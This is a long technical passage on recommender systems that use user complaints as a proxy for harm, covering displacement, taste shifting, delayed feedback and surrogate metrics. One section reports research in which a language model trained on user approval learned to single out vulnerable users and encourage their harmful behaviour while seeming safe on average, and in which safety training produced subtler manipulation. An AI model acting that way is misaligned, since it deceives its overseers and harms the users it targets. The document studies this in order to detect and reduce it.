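The goal has variance a, the discrepancy has variance b, and their covariance is c. With illustrative values of a = 4, b = 1 and c = 0, each extra point of the proxy comes with about 0.8 extra points of the goal. Harm keeps falling as the operator optimises the proxy harder, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among the remaining items shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign.

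The outcome can be much worse if the discrepancy has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme values are far more common than in a normal distribution. The highest proxy scores then come mostly from the discrepancy. In one example, where large discrepancies also tend to accompany low values of the goal, optimising the proxy drives the goal to its minimum. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) also describes a middle case, in which further optimisation becomes useless.

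Once the ranker has removed the items that people report, the rest have nearly the same complaint rate, because the rate can't fall below zero. The ranker then chooses among them by predicted engagement.

### Replacing noticed harm with unnoticed harm

As an illustration, suppose 200 of 10,000 impressions cause harm that users notice and another 200 cause harm that they don't. The operator cuts the first group to 20 and fills the 180 freed impressions with engaging items, 40% of which cause unnoticed harm.

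| Type of impression | Share that draw a complaint | Impressions before | Complaints before | Impressions after | Complaints after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticed harm | 2% | 200 | 4.00 | 20 | 0.40 |
| Unnoticed harm | 0.05% | 200 | 0.10 | 272 | 0.14 |
| Harmless | 0.01% | 9,600 | 0.96 | 9,708 | 0.97 |
| Total | | 10,000 | 5.06 | 10,000 | 1.51 |

Complaints fall by 70%, but harmful impressions fall by only 27%, from 400 to 292. Before the change, there was one complaint for every 79 harmful impressions. An operator who still relied on that ratio would estimate that 119 harmful impressions remained, about 41% of the true number.

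Complaints also reveal almost nothing about the replacements:

| Share of replacements that do unnoticed harm | Fall in complaints | Fall in harmful impressions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.8% | 45% |
| 40% | 70.2% | 27% |
| 100% | 69.4% | 0% |

These figures weight every harm equally. If an unnoticed harm were 2.5 times as bad as a noticed one, total harm in the 40% case would not change, and at any higher ratio it would rise.

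The 40% is deliberately pessimistic. If the replacements were like the rest of the feed, where about 2% of impressions do unnoticed harm, harmful impressions would fall by 44%. Displacement is a serious problem only if the replacements are worse than average, which could happen if the qualities that hold people's attention also harm them. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (July 2026) named infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations as concerns for users' wellbeing.

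Evidence of displacement on deployed systems is indirect. In Meta's test on Reels, low survey ratings fell far more than rule violations did, so a proxy can improve much more than another measure of harm. But violations fell too, and the test doesn't show what replaced the videos that people disliked.

### Showing harmful posts to people who don't complain

A personalised penalty can also lower complaints by changing who sees a post. Suppose a post would hurt two people equally, but one reports such posts once in 1,000 impressions and the other once in 100,000 (illustrative rates). With X's August 2026 weight of -234, the predicted report subtracts 0.234 from the post's score for the first person and 0.002 for the second. A 5% chance of a like adds 0.025 to each score, so the post drops out of the first person's feed and stays in the second's.

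A penalty on predicted reports can move a post from someone likely to report it to someone unlikely to. The operator wants this if the second person doesn't mind the post. But the system could make the same prediction for a 13-year-old who is upset by the post and doesn't know how to report it. X has deployed this kind of penalty, though we can't tell from its code how often harmful posts end up with people who are hurt by them but don't report them.

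The clearest demonstration of such targeting comes from chatbots. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on approval and disapproval from simulated users. In one setting the chatbot played a therapist, and some users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users did this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Average measures of safety could easily miss this. Adding safety training or filtering out bad conversations helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

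The experiment used artificial users whose descriptions contained clues about how gullible they were. A recommender instead has a long record of what each person has tolerated.

### How recommendations can shift tastes

A feed may also lower complaints by changing what people object to. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models how recommendations affect people's tastes for harmful content. In the model, the recommender shows a few items, none of them harmful, and the user either picks one of these or chooses independently from everything available, including harmful items elsewhere on the internet.

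As in Google's retrieval model, the user and each item have a vector, here u and v, which together give the item's logit, v · u. The item's score is exp(v · u). If S is the total score of a group of items, then:

P(click) = S of the items shown ÷ (S of the items shown + k)

P(harm) = (1 - P(click)) × S of harmful items ÷ S of all items

objective = P(click) - λ × P(harm)

A larger k makes people more likely to look elsewhere, and λ sets how many clicks the operator would give up to prevent harm. If tastes never change, the best policy is to show the highest-scoring safe items whatever the value of λ, because each click on a safe item is one less chance to choose a harmful one. Adding a heavy penalty for harm could therefore leave the feed unchanged.

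This changes once tastes respond to what people watch. Averaged over the choices a user might make, the new vector is:

next u = β × u₀ + α × v + (1 - α - β) × current u

The user's inherent taste is u₀, and v is the item they chose. In the main experiments, β is 0.15, and α is 0.5 for safe items and 0.25 for harmful ones. A user who watched the same safe film forever would end up with a vector made up of 23% inherent taste and 77% film. If the film resembled harmful ones, the user would also become more likely to choose harmful films.

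The user's tastes stop moving at a stationary point, where the pull of the chosen items balances the pull of inherent taste:

stationary u = (β × u₀ + sum over all items of α × P(item) × v) ÷ (β + sum over all items of α × P(item))

The probabilities on the right depend on u, so a computer has to solve the equation by guessing a value, calculating the right-hand side and using the result as the next guess. Chee and colleagues prove that this leads to a single answer if every item vector is short enough:

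length of v < (1/6) × (√(L² + 12 × (α for safe items + β) ÷ (5 × n × d × α for harmful items)) - L)

L is the length of u₀, n is the number of items and d is the number of elements in each vector. Short vectors make choices less sensitive to taste, so a small shift in taste can't keep amplifying itself. Chee and colleagues say that rescaling the vectors can always satisfy the condition without changing the initial scores. But shrinking the item vectors also weakens the effect of each choice on later scores, so the rescaled model behaves differently. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, and in their main experiments the simulated tastes settled close to the calculated point.

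The experiments were semi-synthetic. Users' initial tastes came from real film ratings, and their reactions came from the model. For each of five genres, Chee and colleagues took 100 films and 100 users from the MovieLens dataset. They counted a film as harmful if IMDB's parental guide rated it "Severe" in any category, such as violence or profanity. The table compares a policy based on fixed tastes with one that accounts for how they will change, with λ set to 100.

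| Genre | P(click), fixed tastes | P(click), changing tastes | P(harm), fixed tastes | P(harm), changing tastes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 0.778 | 0.810 | 0.071 | 0.055 |
| Adventure | 0.645 | 0.676 | 0.048 | 0.041 |
| Comedy | 0.645 | 0.717 | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| Fantasy | 0.603 | 0.649 | 0.040 | 0.034 |
| Sci-fi | 0.749 | 0.812 | 0.054 | 0.037 |

Anticipating the change reduced harm by 15–31% and also raised clicks, because the resulting policy drew people towards safe films unlike the harmful ones. A simpler method, which alternated between choosing the best films for current tastes and updating those tastes, did about as well for fantasy, but Chee and colleagues prove that in other cases it can be arbitrarily far from the best policy.

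A "Severe" rating for swearing is a crude proxy for harm, and nobody knows whether real tastes follow the model's equations. The model also doesn't include complaints. But it does show how a platform could remove everything users report and still lead them towards harmful material on other sites, where the platform's complaint data would never record the result.

### Systems that learn to change their users

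In Chee and colleagues' model, a policy that ignores users' changing tastes can shift them by accident. Other researchers worry that a system could learn to shift tastes because doing so increases its reward. This could happen with reinforcement learning, which trains a system to maximise total reward over a sequence of decisions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, argue that a recommendation can change a user's opinions, that the new opinions affect what the user clicks on later, and that those clicks raise the system's reward. A system that learns from long sequences of interactions can therefore learn to change users' opinions because doing so raises its reward, even if its designers never intended this. They say that a system exploits "user tampering" if it makes recommendations it would not have learned to make in a world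 where recommendations did not affect people's preferences.

Researchers tested the argument on simulated users who received 30 political articles in a row from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. The simulation assumed that articles from the opposing side made people more partisan. With left-wing users, the system first tested their reactions, then showed them mostly right-wing articles they were unlikely to click on. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't use the tactic on centrists because it couldn't change them. The system gained little by polarising people, since a crude policy without this tactic received similar rewards.

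Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose checking for such changes before launch. They train a model on past choices to predict how a new recommender would shift users' tastes. They then estimate how much users would enjoy the same items with their original tastes, or with the tastes they would have developed from random recommendations. If users would enjoy the items much less, this suggests that the recommender would change their tastes to suit its content. The same measures can be used as a penalty in training.

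| Simulated recommender | Engagement with current tastes | With original tastes | With tastes formed by random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term system scored highest on engagement, but its users ended up with content that would not have engaged them originally. The penalty prevented most of this but reduced engagement by 30%. The short-term system also shifted tastes, though less, so avoiding long-term optimisation reduces the problem without removing it.

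When Carroll and colleagues trained and evaluated recommenders with a learned model of users, the model gave the unpenalised system a combined score of 7.17, more than twice its true score of 3.36. The model still ranked the penalised system higher. An operator could therefore use such a model to compare candidate systems, but shouldn't trust its scores as measures of safety. Carroll and colleagues also designed the simulation so that manipulation would benefit the recommender, which may not be true of a real platform.

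If the reward subtracted complaints, a system could increase its reward in the same way by getting people used to content they once reported. This is an inference, since neither simulation includes complaints. X's ranking formula is less of a concern because it scores one impression at a time and does not reward making someone more tolerant later.

A field experiment shows a deployed recommender learning from an attempt to protect users. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a short-video platform that promoted clips of celebrities telling people to go to sleep. A randomly chosen group was more likely to see the clips between 1 and 5 a.m. During the campaign week, the group's late-night use rose by 14.75% and its overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the clips stopped. According to Luo and colleagues, the recommender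 learned from people's reactions that they liked celebrity videos and showed them more.

The random assignment makes the increase in use convincing. The explanation rests on further analysis of what people watched, which suggests that the system detected an existing taste rather than creating one. Still, the experiment shows that an operator can't treat a protective measure as separate from the recommender, because the recommender may learn something from the measure that defeats its purpose.

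### Making complaints harder to send

An operator can reduce complaints without changing the feed by making them harder to send. In October 2025 the European Commission preliminarily found that Facebook and Instagram had added unnecessary steps to their tools for reporting illegal content and used confusing designs that could discourage people from reporting. Meta denied breaking the law, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Meta and TikTok found in breach of Digital Services Act*.

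On 30 November 2026 the European Commission made Meta's promises to simplify reporting legally binding and gave the company four months to carry them out, according to *Commission accepts Meta’s commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026) reports that users will reach the reporting tools in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. Meta will also remove messages suggesting that people consult a lawyer before reporting something.

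If one person in ten gave up at each click (an illustrative rate), 81% would get through two clicks, 31% would get through 11 and 12% would get through 20. The new two-click design would then produce 2.6 to 6.7 times as many reports from the same amount of illegal content. An analyst who compares reports in Europe before and after the change could easily mistake the increase for a surge in harm.

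Three days later the Commission issued another preliminary finding, on scam advertisements. It said that users lacked adequate tools for reporting these advertisements even when they recognised them (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Ranking by predicted reports can do little about scams that people have no good way to report.

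None of these findings shows that Meta made reporting difficult in order to improve a complaint metric, though older documents come closer. An internal strategy note from August 2019 suggested reviewing fewer user reports to save money, according to Newslaundry's *Facebook review team faced cost cuts amid rise in divisive content* (2021). ProPakistani, summarising a Wall Street Journal investigation, writes that Facebook cut human review of hate-speech complaints and made other changes to reduce the number of complaints, which made its automated enforcement look more effective than it was. Cost may have been the main motive for these changes.

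### Creators adapt

Creators learn what a ranking system rewards, and the evidence for this on deployed platforms is fairly strong. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour "meaningful social interactions", which included comments. The Wall Street Journal (2021) reported that Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, blamed the change for the success of a divisive post about race, which drew 16,000 comments, many criticising BuzzFeed for publishing it. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on self-care and animals had trouble reaching people.

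*Choosing the Right Weights* (Milli, Pierson and Garg, 2023) cites leaked Facebook research in which European political parties said the change had forced them to be more negative. Some felt it had led them to more extreme policies. These are creators' own accounts, and BuzzFeed had a commercial interest in the ranking, but the accounts come from different countries and lines of work and describe the same effect.

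Those creators were responding to a reward for engagement. A penalty for complaints gives them a reason to avoid whatever provokes reports, which may not be the harmful part. In a hypothetical case, a diet channel that draws reports for displaying calorie counts could drop the numbers and keep the message. *CHASE* (2026) studies the general problem of outside producers rewriting content to suit a fixed ranker, and how the whole collection changes as a result.

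In a model of two competing producers, Milli and colleagues show that each puts effort into manipulating a signal in proportion to the signal's weight divided by how hard it is to manipulate. Both make the same effort, so neither gains a higher position and the effort is wasted. Users are no worse off, but only because the model assumes that manipulation doesn't change an item's value to them. That assumption is more plausible for a misleading headline than for a political party that adopts harsher policies.

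### When the proxy holds well enough

Penalising complaints may still work well in practice. Platforms usually combine many signals, and employees set the weights using experiments, surveys and their own judgement. They can change a weight the same day they see strange results, as X's frequent revisions suggest. Most published effects are also only a few per cent, far smaller than the 90% cut in noticed harm in the displacement example. Harm fell even in that example, and the operator's main mistake would have been to report a 70% improvement.

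Other signals have often improved too. Google's retrieval model, trained on dislikes, also reduced dismissals, and TikTok's survey model reduced reports. If these systems had been replacing obvious problems with hidden ones on a large scale, other signals might have shown it, though dismissals and reports would miss much the same harms as the signals used in training.

The work by Milli and colleagues on weights adds evidence from Facebook. Without manipulation, their formula for the best weight is:

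weight ∝ value-faithfulness ÷ variance of the prediction

Value-faithfulness is how much more often people take an action on an item they value than on one they don't. For a negative signal, such as a complaint, it is how much more often they don't take the action on an item they value. Suppose a rare signal has a faithfulness of 0.3 and a variance of 0.09, while a common one has 0.1 and 0.01. The common signal should get three times the weight, although it is less faithful, because its predictions vary much less. Noise alone can therefore be a reason not to give a rare complaint signal a large weight.

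Milli and colleagues applied the formula to data on about 70 million links shared on Facebook. The resulting weights favoured links that users valued. They also reduced misinformation and raised the quality of the sites, although the calculation included neither. The analysis used existing data, so creators had no chance to respond to the new weights.

Human control also fails sometimes. Facebook once gave every emoji reaction five times the weight of a like, and its staff later found that the weight on the angry reaction had increased misinformation and toxic content. A company can also minimise complaints more strongly than any single weight suggests. If it approves dozens of changes a year partly because each one lowers complaints, those approvals add to the pressure the weights already apply, and nobody has tuned how much they add.

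### Keeping complaints informative

Combining several proxies helps if they fail for different reasons. Majka and El-Mhamdi suggest this as a direction for research, on the grounds that averaging reduces variance. If N signals have errors of equal size with a correlation of r, averaging them leaves this share of the error variance:

remaining share = r + (1 - r) ÷ N

If the errors in different signals have a correlation of r = 0.5, averaging four signals leaves 62.5% of the error variance of a single signal, and averaging a hundred still leaves slightly more than 50%. Reports, blocks and "not interested" taps share an important source of error because people have to notice a problem before using any of them. A classifier trained on expert reviews has different weaknesses. If it replaced half of the 72 harmful substitutes in the displacement example with harmless items, harm would fall by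 36% instead of 27%, while complaints would hardly change.

For serious harms, the operator can also penalise a post according to how often viewers in general complain about it, rather than how likely each individual viewer is to complain. People who never report anything would then benefit from other people's reports, although the operator would need to guard against coordinated reporting campaigns.

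At least one measure of harm should stay out of training, such as the audit of sampled impressions. *Better Call Reward* (2026), on training models for legal reasoning, describes two ways to compare such a measure with the proxy. One is to calculate the correlation between them over a moving window and watch for a decline. But in the benign case described by Majka and El-Mhamdi, this correlation approaches zero while the goal keeps improving, so a decline is a reason to investigate rather than proof of failure. The other is to track the gap between their gains:

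gap = gain in the proxy - α × gain in the true measure

Here α converts one measure into the units of the other, using an early period in which the two are assumed to move together. If complaints and audited harm both fell by 5% in that period, α would be 1. If complaints later fell by 70% in total and harm by 27%, the gap would be 43 percentage points. The calculation fails if the two measures had already diverged during the early period. The audit also loses its independence if managers approve changes mainly because they improve its results.

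The most direct remedy is to limit how far the system minimises complaints. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which a system's score on a learned model of human preferences kept rising while its score on a separate reference model peaked and then fell. The reference model was also a stand-in for people, but the pattern suggests stopping before the proxy reaches its best value. *CHASE* cites research that supports stopping early, and research showing that a common alternative, a penalty for departing too far from the original system, doesn't always prevent severe failures.

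An operator can raise the weight on complaints in small steps and audit harm after each one. If complaints keep falling but audited harm doesn't, the operator should go back to the previous weight.

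## Learning when complaints and harms arrive late

An operator who raises the weight on complaints and then audits harm must decide how long to wait before auditing. Complaints may arrive days after an impression and reviewers' decisions weeks after that, while some harm takes months to develop. If the system keeps training in the meantime, it can treat impressions whose signals are delayed as if they had none.

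### Three delays

The delay between exposure and complaint depends partly on how soon people notice a problem. A viewer may report a graphic video within seconds, but someone who buys shoes through a fraudulent advertisement has no reason to complain until the shoes fail to arrive.

The delay between a complaint and its verified label is the time a reviewer takes to decide whether the complaint was justified. Until the reviewer decides, the operator doesn't know whether to train on the complaint as evidence of harm or as a mistake.

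The delay between exposure and harm is separate from the delay between exposure and complaint. Some people report a scam on sight, before anyone has lost money to it. For someone with an eating disorder, the damage from weeks of diet videos may appear so late that they can no longer find any of the videos to report.

Published figures on how long moderation takes are easy to misread. In their work on harmful YouTube videos, Li and colleagues write that 70.7% of moderation decisions take more than 30 days. They took the figure from the 2025 version of *The DSA Transparency Database* (2023), by Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci. EU law requires large platforms to file a statement in a public database when they remove or restrict content. Trujillo and colleagues analysed the statements from the database's first 100 days, to 2 January 2024.

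The 70.7% applies only to YouTube. Pinterest took more than 30 days to make 70.8% of its decisions, Facebook 21.5% and Snapchat 14.1%, while TikTok made 89% of its decisions on the day the content appeared. TikTok filed more than half of the statements in the study, so nearly half of all decisions across the eight platforms came on the same day as the content.

These times also run from the content's creation, not from the complaint, so a decision on a two-year-old video that a user reported yesterday counts as taking two years. Nearly 94% of YouTube's statements concerned content that it classed as "other", mostly advertisements, so the figure is a poor guide to videos. Complaints that reviewers rejected don't appear. The platforms fill in the database themselves, and *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) notes that problems with the data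 persisted a year after the database launched. To learn how long its own labels take, an operator has to record when each complaint arrived and when a reviewer decided it.

### When "no complaint yet" counts as "no complaint"

Suppose that 2% of impressions eventually lead to a complaint, and that the delays follow an exponential distribution with an average of five days. (These numbers are illustrative.) The share of complaints that have arrived by a given age is then:

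share arrived = 1 - exp(-age ÷ average delay)

After one day, only 18% of the complaints have arrived. An analyst who counts all the remaining impressions as free of complaints will estimate a complaint rate of 0.36%.

| Age of impressions | Share of complaints in | Naive estimate of the complaint rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 18% | 0.36% |
| 3 days | 45% | 0.90% |
| 7 days | 75% | 1.51% |
| 14 days | 94% | 1.88% |
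| 30 days | 99.8% | 2.00% |

*A Feedback Shift Correction in Predicting Conversion Rates under Delayed Feedback* (2020) describes the same error in advertising, where an example has the wrong label until its delayed feedback arrives. With complaints, this error makes new items look safer than old ones. In the worked example with X's weights, a post with a report probability of 0.0004 scored -0.040. A model trained only on day-old impressions with these delays would predict a probability of about 0.00007, which would raise the post's score to 0.036. The post could then spread widely before most complaints arrived.

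The simplest remedy is to wait for late feedback before labeling a recommendation. *Multi-Objective Ranking for Live-Streaming* (2026) collects rare actions, such as following a channel, for several days after each recommendation before it fixes the label. It pairs that label with the data available at the time of the recommendation, so the model doesn't train on information it won't have when it ranks. But if an operator waits two weeks for complaints, its model has no training data on scams from the past two weeks. *Delayed Feedback Modeling for Post-Click Gross Merchandise Volume Prediction* (2026) describes this as a trade-off between fresh models and correct labels, and notes that nearly all research on it is about whether a click on an advertisement leads to a purchase. The methods below come largely from that research, with complaints in place of purchases.

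### Modelling the delay

In advertising, a purchase can come up to a month after someone sees an advertisement. Chapelle's *Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (2014) deals with this by adding a second model, which estimates how long the delay will be. For complaints, let p be the probability that an impression ever leads to one, and m the average delay in days. With exponential delays, the two things an operator can observe have these likelihoods:

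complaint after d days: p × exp(-d ÷ m) ÷ m

no complaint after e days: 1 - p + p × exp(-e ÷ m)

The second line covers both impressions that will never draw a complaint and those whose complaint has not arrived yet. Training selects the values of p and m that make the whole record most likely. In practice, p and m depend on the user and the item. According to *Addressing Delayed Feedback for Continuous Training with Neural Networks in CTR prediction* (2019), the original method uses logistic regression for p and discards the delay model after training.

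The model can also estimate how likely a silent impression is to draw a complaint later:

P(complaint still to come | none after e days) = p × exp(-e ÷ m) ÷ (1 - p + p × exp(-e ÷ m))

With the numbers above, this probability is 1.6% after one day, only slightly below the 2% for a new impression. After 14 days it is 0.12%, so the operator can safely treat the impression as a negative example.

An analyst who only needs an average rate can use a simpler correction, which counts each impression according to the share of its complaints that should have arrived:

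corrected rate = complaints so far ÷ sum over impressions of the share arrived at that age

Suppose there are 10,000 impressions from yesterday, 10,000 from a week ago and 10,000 from a month ago, and they have produced about 386 complaints so far. Dividing by all 30,000 impressions gives a naive rate of 1.3%. The corrected denominator is about 19,300, which gives the true rate of 2%.

The correction removes the bias, but the estimate remains imprecise until more complaints arrive. After one day, 10,000 impressions have produced about 36 complaints, so the corrected rate has a standard error of about 0.33 percentage points. Once every complaint has arrived, the standard error would be 0.14 percentage points.

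The average delay is also hard to estimate from recent data. In this example, complaints that arrive within a day have an average delay of under half a day, while the average for all complaints is five days. Fitting p and m together avoids this underestimate, but the fit still requires some older impressions, because a complaint rate of 4% with an average delay of ten and a half days would produce the same number of first-day complaints as a rate of 2% with an average delay of five days.

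### When delays differ between harms

Using one delay model for all content can mislead an operator who uses complaints to compare types of content. Suppose graphic videos and scam advertisements both eventually draw complaints on 2% of impressions, but the average delay is half a day for the videos and 20 days for the scams. The table shows estimates after one day (all numbers are illustrative).

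| | Graphic videos | Scam advertisements |
|---|---|---|
| True complaint rate | 2% | 2% |
| Share of complaints in | 86% | 4.9% |
| Naive estimate | 1.73% | 0.10% |
| Corrected with one five-day average | 9.5% | 0.54% |
| Corrected with separate averages | 2% | 2% |

The shared correction raises both estimates by the same proportion, so the videos still look nearly 18 times worse than the scams. Separate averages fix this, but the estimate for scams then comes from multiplying about ten complaints per 10,000 impressions by 20.

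Real delays are less regular than this. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google (2021) report in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* that delays differ between advertisers, have long tails, often fit no standard distribution and can change over time. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2018) estimates the distribution of delays without assuming its shape. That helps with long tails, but a redesign of the reporting tool could still change the delays suddenly.

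Another approach trains a model to identify examples with no response yet that will get one later. In *Unbiased Delayed Feedback Label Correction for Conversion Rate Prediction* (2023), the accuracy of such a model, measured by AUC, fell from 0.87 to 0.78 as the delay grew. The method may well work worst, then, for complaints about scams and other harms that people take a long time to recognise. Even a perfect correction would recover only the complaints that users eventually make, so it would miss harms they never report.

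### Reviewers' decisions arrive in a biased order

When an operator trains a model on verified labels, decisions to uphold or reject complaints can both arrive late, and the early ones may not be typical. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of complaints are justified. Within a week, reviewers settle 80% of the unjustified complaints but only 20% of the justified ones, which take more investigation. They will have decided 680 of 1,000 complaints and upheld 40. A model trained on these decisions will learn that about 6% of complaints are justified.

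Gaikwad (2026), in *Delay Complexity Dimension*, measures how much information such incomplete data contains. Effective coverage is the share of the original uncertainty about the labels that the available data removes. For complaints that look alike to the model, it is:

effective coverage = q + (1 - q) × (H of all cases - H of pending cases) ÷ H of all cases

The share of cases decided is q. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty that is highest when the two answers are equally likely. Here q is 0.68, and H is 0.50 for all complaints but 0.69 for pending ones, because half of those are justified:

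effective coverage = 0.68 + 0.32 × (0.50 - 0.69) ÷ 0.50 = about 0.56

The operator has 68% of the decisions but only 56% of the information. Pending cases can be more informative than they are here. If half of all complaints were justified, 80% of the pending ones would be, and the model could learn from the fact that a case is still pending.

Gaikwad also analyses a learner that can get some labels immediately. If n cases each have a chance q of an early decision, the effective sample size is roughly n × q, and immediate labels for a random B of them raise it to n × q + B. For example, if reviewers normally decide 10% of 1,000 scam complaints within a week, moving 200 random ones to the front of the queue triples the effective sample from 100 to 300. The proof assumes that the learner already knows how likely each pending case is to be positive, which an operator would have to estimate in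 practice. But the random sample is useful even without the theorem, because operators can compare its labels with the other early decisions to see how unrepresentative those decisions are.

### Learning through an early signal

Late outcomes are easier to learn about when an earlier signal helps predict them. *Learning from Delayed Outcomes via Proxies with Applications to Recommender Systems* (Mann, Gowal and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a shop that wants to recommend ebooks customers will finish within 90 days. New books arrive every day, so the shop would lose sales if it waited 90 days to learn about each one. How far a customer has read after one day is an early clue to whether they will finish in time.

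Their method uses one model to predict the early signal from the item and another to predict the late outcome from the early signal:

P(late outcome | item) = sum over early signals of P(late outcome | early signal) × P(early signal | item)

The first model can update within a day. Updates to the second must wait for late outcomes, but it doesn't take the item as an input, so it can be trained on old items and applied to new ones immediately. Suppose past data show harm in 30% of cases where a viewer hid a video and 2% of cases where the viewer didn't. If 10% of viewers hide a new video on its first day, the estimated probability of harm is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 4.8%.

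Mann and colleagues judge the method by its regret, the extra prediction error a system accumulates compared with the best possible predictor. Let D be the number of predictions the system makes before an outcome arrives, and N the number of items. In the worst case, regret grows with D × N for a model that ignores early signals and with D + N for the two-step method. If D is 10,000 and N is 1,000, the product is 10 million and the sum is 11,000. The full formulas also include other factors, such as the number of possible early signals.

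The advantage is greatest when a system must make many predictions about a new item before any outcome arrives, as when a post goes viral. It largely disappears when the mix of items is stable, because the direct model's regret then also grows only with D + N.

The early signal also has to be informative. In one experiment, the researchers predicted whether software projects on GitHub would have at least three updates in three weeks, using the first week as the early signal. When they switched to busier projects, the two-step models adapted about two and a half weeks sooner than the direct one. In another experiment, they used people's behaviour after two days to predict whether they would still have and use an item from an online marketplace after seven. The two-step method did better than the direct model when new items appeared daily. It did worse with a stable set of items, because two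 days of behaviour didn't capture everything that mattered about an item.

A third version, which adds a correction based on the item itself, matched the direct model in the stable case and kept the advantage with new items. An operator who uses early complaints to predict harm should probably include such a correction. But learning the correction requires late outcomes, so someone still has to measure the harm eventually.

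### Choosing while outcomes are pending

A bandit algorithm chooses repeatedly among options, such as several ways of ranking a feed, and shifts towards those that do well as it learns. When feedback is slow, many of its past choices have no result yet. *Linear and Neural Dueling Bandits with Delayed Feedback* (2026) compares leaving these cases out until they resolve, filling them in with the algorithm's own predictions, and applying inverse propensity weighting to the feedback received so far. Filling them in introduces bias, since a model that wrongly predicts a post is safe will then learn from that prediction as if it were real feedback.

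Early observations can help here as well. Gaikwad cites a result by Esposito and colleagues for bandits that see an intermediate state before the final outcome. Leaving out constants, their regret grows as:

√((K + the smaller of S and d) × T)

In this formula, K is the number of options, S the number of possible intermediate states, d the delay in rounds and T the total number of rounds. With K = 10, d = 1,000 and T = 100,000, the formula gives about 1,200 for four possible states. For a thousand or more states it gives about 10,000, the same as without early observations. A few broad categories, such as "watched", "skipped" and "hid", may therefore be more useful than a detailed record.

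Some outcomes arrive gradually, such as the total amount a viewer spends on a live streamer. *Temporary Adaptation with Partial Feedback for Long-Term Value Prediction in Live Streaming* (2026) creates provisional labels from the part that has arrived and uses them to adapt the model to recent examples. It keeps this adaptation separate from the model's permanent learning, which uses only complete labels. On two datasets, the separation worked better than making the provisional updates permanent. A platform could treat early complaints the same way, by lowering a post's score for a few days and removing the adjustment if reviewers clear the post. A group filing coordinated complaints could then delay a post but wouldn't permanently change the model.

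### When an early measure can replace a late one

The same idea appears in experiments. An operator who wants to know whether a new feed will harm people over three months may have only two weeks of data, and so looks for a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the late outcome. It is valid if the treatment, here the new feed, affects the late outcome only through the early measures:

P(late outcome | early measures, treatment) = P(late outcome | early measures)

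Once an analyst knows a user's early measures, also knowing which feed the user had should not help predict the later outcome. Mann and colleagues make the same assumption about items, that the item makes no further difference to the later outcome once the early signal is known.

Complaints can easily fail this condition. Suppose a new feed shows fewer shocking videos but keeps people watching later at night. Past data show harm after three months in 10% of users who complained in the first week and 4% of those who didn't. (The numbers are illustrative.)

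| | Current feed | New feed |
|---|---|---|
| Users who complain in the first week | 5% | 2% |
| Later harm among those who complain | 10% | 10% |
| Later harm among everyone else | 4% | 5% |
| Harm predicted from complaints | 4.3% | 4.1% |
| Actual harm | 4.3% | 5.1% |

Based on the complaints, we would expect a small improvement, but harm rises by almost a fifth. The feed affects harm through lost sleep, and this effect doesn't pass through complaints. The condition also fails if the operator only moves the report button, because that changes complaints without changing harm.

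Economists reduce the problem by combining many early measures into a surrogate index. Using past users whose early and late results are both available, the analyst fits a model that predicts the late outcome from all the early measures together. The analyst then applies the model to everyone in the new experiment and estimates the long-term effect as the difference between the two groups' average predictions. In the example, adding late-night viewing to the index could correct the forecast. Another candidate is a survey about a whole session, which Cunningham and colleagues say one platform recommended as a middle step between questions about single items and questions about wellbeing.

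The index is reliable only if users are randomly assigned to the two feeds, the early measures together capture every way the feed affects the late outcome, and the relationship between early and late results is the same as in the past data. Adding early measures makes the second condition more plausible, but a short experiment can't confirm it because the late outcome hasn't happened yet. An operator can at least test the index on old experiments by comparing its forecasts with what happened.

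### Short and long tests that disagreed

Even the same measure can mislead when it is read early. YouTube's demotion of tabloid-style videos, described earlier, lowered watch time at three weeks but not at three months. *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021) probably describes the same change, and reports that demoting "salacious or tabloid-type content" raised watch time by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with no limits. A launch test of a week or two would have counted against the demotion.

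In Facebook's holdout with fewer quality terms, activity was higher after a month but lower after two years. When YouTube began to use watch time as well as clicks in 2012, views immediately fell by 20%, but retention rose in the long term. A short test can also show the right direction of an effect but the wrong size. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed, time on the site had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended.

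Most of these results are public because a company chose to describe them or somebody leaked them, so they can't show how often short and long tests disagree. They also concern activity, which takes weeks to settle even though platforms can measure it every day. Harm is slower and harder to measure, so an operator has less reason to trust a two-week result about it.

### Predicting return visits

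In *Retentive Relevance* (2025), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta tried to get an earlier view of retention by showing people a video and asking how likely they were to come back to the platform for similar posts. They collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. Unlike Kuaishou's survey, this one could appear after a video the user had skipped.

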